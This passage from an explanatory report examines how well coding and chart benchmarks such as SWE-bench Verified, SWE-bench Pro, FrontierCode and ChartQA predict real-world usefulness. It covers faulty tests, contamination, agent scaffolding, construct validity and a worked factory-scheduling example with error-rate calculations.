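Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also correlated the benchmark leads with the rating leads. They report 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. For the change to GPT-5, they report −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in a table, but the seven pairs above give about +0.30. These correlations are weak evidence because each uses only seven pairs, and some types of task had as few as 35 ratings. The disagreement over which model was better is easier to interpret.

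One likely reason is that benchmarks mostly give an agent a complete task and leave it to work alone. Users sent a median of ten messages per session, so they also cared about how the agent responded to corrections and vague requests. When the agent ran on GPT-5, they sent 32% fewer messages and there were 16% fewer uploads of finished code. The researchers suggest that people gave up earlier.

User ratings are also imperfect evidence about technical work, because a user can be happy with a program that contains a mistake. Satisfaction correlated at only about 0.12 with whether code was uploaded to the project, and uploading is only a rough sign that the work was useful.

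Neither of these studies tested chart reading, but image tests can have a related problem. In the HumanEval-V results, a model's score on short questions about diagrams poorly predicted how well it wrote code from diagrams.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified looks much more like a programmer's job than HumanEval does, and Yu and colleagues used it as their main measure of success. But in February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and contamination.

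At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In many cases, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the original programmer's solution, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the tests cover three issues but the description mentions only one.

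The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them, but the 82 faulty ones are still 16% of the full 500. According to Kadam, the best system had reached 97.00% by September 1, 2026, so it failed only 15 problems. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The engineers may have been too strict about some of them, and a capable model can guess some missing details or may have seen the original fix in training.

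OpenAI found that models had seen some of the fixes. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could repeat parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix and its exact line numbers when given only the problem's identification code. These examples don't show how many points memory added to the models' scores.

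OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automatic search, which flagged 286 problems as suspicious. A team using AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken. The reviewers looked closely only at the flagged problems, so there may be other broken ones.

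Some of the broken problems in SWE-bench Pro have tests that reject correct solutions, while others have tests that pass incomplete ones, so a buyer can't correct a score by adding a fixed number of points. Tasks taken from real projects are realistic, but their tests were written to check one particular change and can be a poor standard for judging a different solution.

### What FrontierCode grades

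Even a sound test suite checks only what the code does. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 456,000 code changes that AI agents proposed to real projects. The people who maintain these projects accepted between 35% and 64% of the changes, while the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. Maintainers reject changes for many reasons, some unrelated to quality, but they also read the code, which a test suite doesn't do.

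Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, the quality of the model's tests, style, and whether the change stays within the scope of the request. An outside description, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, also lists hidden tests as part of the grading.

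Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. It draws on more projects and adds tasks such as repairing security flaws and making code faster. Its reference solutions change, on average, 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

Each FrontierCode 2.0 score is a weighted total of the criteria, but a solution that fails a "blocking" criterion gets zero. For example, if a maintainer requires old features to keep working as a blocking criterion, a neat and well-tested change that breaks one of them gets zero. A change that works but ignores the project's naming style might lose only a few points. A score of 45% therefore means that solutions received 45% of the credit on average, not that 45% of them were ready to use.

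| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to last, so there is little sign that the company designed the new version of the benchmark to favor its product. SWE-2 also dropped on the newer Terminal-Bench. A developer can tune a model to existing tests, even unintentionally, and a new version of a test may reveal that.

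Tests like these have largely replaced HumanEval in announcements of new models. Kadam lists DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode among the benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026, and Cognition used the same three families of tests to present SWE-2. Announcements also describe finished projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and its examples include three working electronic devices that the models designed. Such examples are evidence that a model can do something at least once, but a buyer also needs to know how often it fails.

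### The software around the model

An agent's published score measures both the model and the software around it. That software controls which tools the model has, what it sees after each step, and when it tries again. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl collected nine Terminal-Bench results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 79.8% with ForgeCode, 62.9% with Terminus 2 (the agent from Terminal-Bench's developers), and 58.0% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

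The margins of error are 3 points or less where the leaderboard gives them, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 22 points. But the teams behind the leading entries may have adjusted their software to this benchmark, and a buyer with different tasks might see a smaller difference.

Small changes to the software may matter less. When Chen, Malhotra and colleagues let users see the agent's plan, ratings rose by about 3%, less than the effect of changing the model. But they changed only one feature of one program, while the Terminal-Bench entries come from different programs.

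Even the instructions a company gives a model in advance may affect its results. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten programming tasks under two sets of instructions that differed only in the agent's name. The chance of at least one success in five attempts was 98.8% with one name and 79.3% with the other. That gap is equivalent to about two of the ten tasks, so it is only weak evidence that the name mattered.

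The testing software also changes over time. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of models, notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026. A higher score after that date could come from a better model, better software or both. Someone choosing a model should therefore test the product they would use, with the same tools and settings.

### Construct validity

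Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to choose observable tasks to represent the quality, then collect evidence that those tasks represent it well.

Gorinova and colleagues apply this idea to coding benchmarks, following earlier work by Wallach and colleagues, who treat AI evaluation as a measurement problem like those in the social sciences. The construct is the ability people care about, such as fixing a bug, and its operationalization is the particular set of tasks and scoring rule used to measure it. Two questions help show how well the operationalization matches the construct.

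One consideration is whether a benchmark covers the whole ability it is meant to measure, which researchers call content validity. SWE-bench Verified is weak here because the tests for each bug come from a single human solution. They may reject other good solutions, even though being able to fix a bug includes finding different solutions.

Discriminant validity is whether a test separates the ability it is meant to measure from other things. A Terminal-Bench score doesn't separate the model's ability from the effects of its software, and a ChartQA score doesn't separate reading printed numbers from estimating values.

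The study by Yu and colleagues provides another kind of evidence, about whether a score predicts a result that people care about. HumanEval scores agreed closely with scores on another set of short problems in the study by Matton and colleagues, but not with performance on repairing whole projects. HumanEval can therefore be a valid test of writing short functions but a poor test of software engineering. A benchmark's validity depends on what someone uses the score to claim, and a buyer's claim is usually about one particular job.

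### A planner with a dashboard

A factory planner might want a model to write each day's machine schedule from a dashboard screenshot and a short text giving the rules. The screenshot shows the waiting jobs, how long each one takes and which machines are free. The planner can compare what this task requires with what HumanEval and ChartQA test.

| Part of the job | What the planner needs | HumanEval | ChartQA |
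|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | Every job, time and machine read correctly from a dashboard | No | Partly: single questions about one chart, with a 5% margin |
| Written rules | Rules in ordinary language turned into code | Partly: one short function with a precise description | No |
| Output | A program that produces a complete schedule | Partly: a short program that runs | No |
| Solver | A correct problem statement for an optimizer | No | No |
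| Check | A schedule that follows every rule and uses the right data | Partly: a few tests of one function | No: one answer compared with a reference |
| Error rate | Few enough bad schedules for this factory | No | No |
| Human review | Someone able to spot a bad schedule in reasonable time | No | No |

The planner can first check whether the model needs the screenshot. Dashboards usually get their numbers from a database or spreadsheet, and the planner may be able to export them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved nearly three times as many MM-OptBench problems when it received the data as text, so for some jobs, exporting a file could help more than buying a better model.

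If the model does have to read the picture, ChartQA's error margin is too wide for this task. Suppose a machine can run for 480 minutes and is fully booked with 12 jobs of 40 minutes each. The model reads each bar as 38 minutes, which ChartQA would accept. The jobs then seem to take 456 minutes, so the optimizer adds a 20-minute job. The work actually takes 500 minutes, and the machine finishes 20 minutes late.

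Software that used the model's figure of 38 minutes could check this schedule against every rule and find nothing wrong. The planner needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's reading. For example, the model could list the values before it writes the program, so that a person can compare them with the dashboard.

The schedule also has to satisfy all the rules at once, because one that breaks a single rule may be as unusable as one that breaks them all. In a small trial by Jiang and colleagues, an agent's solutions to five SWE-bench Verified problems passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one solution passed all of its tests.

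The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a bad schedule does and how many bad schedules the checks catch. If the planner makes 250 schedules a year, the model gets 10% of them wrong, and the checks catch nine out of ten mistakes, then two or three bad schedules will reach the factory floor each year. That may be fine if the result is an hour of overtime, but not if a missed delivery loses a customer. The relevant success rate is for a single attempt, since the planner needs one schedule each morning and may have no quick way to choose the best of several.

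To estimate that rate, the planner could try the model on past days, using the same software and only one attempt per day. A short trial can find a bad model quickly but can't prove that a good one is safe. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 perfect schedules, this limit is still 9.5%. It takes 149 to bring it below 2%, and the calculation holds only if future days resemble past ones. The trial should therefore include difficult days, such as those when a machine broke down or the dashboard left out a job's duration.

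On days with missing information, the best response may be a question instead of a schedule, so the planner should record whether the model asks one. The planner should also record how long a person takes to review each result, because even an accurate model won't save time if checking a schedule takes longer than writing it by hand.
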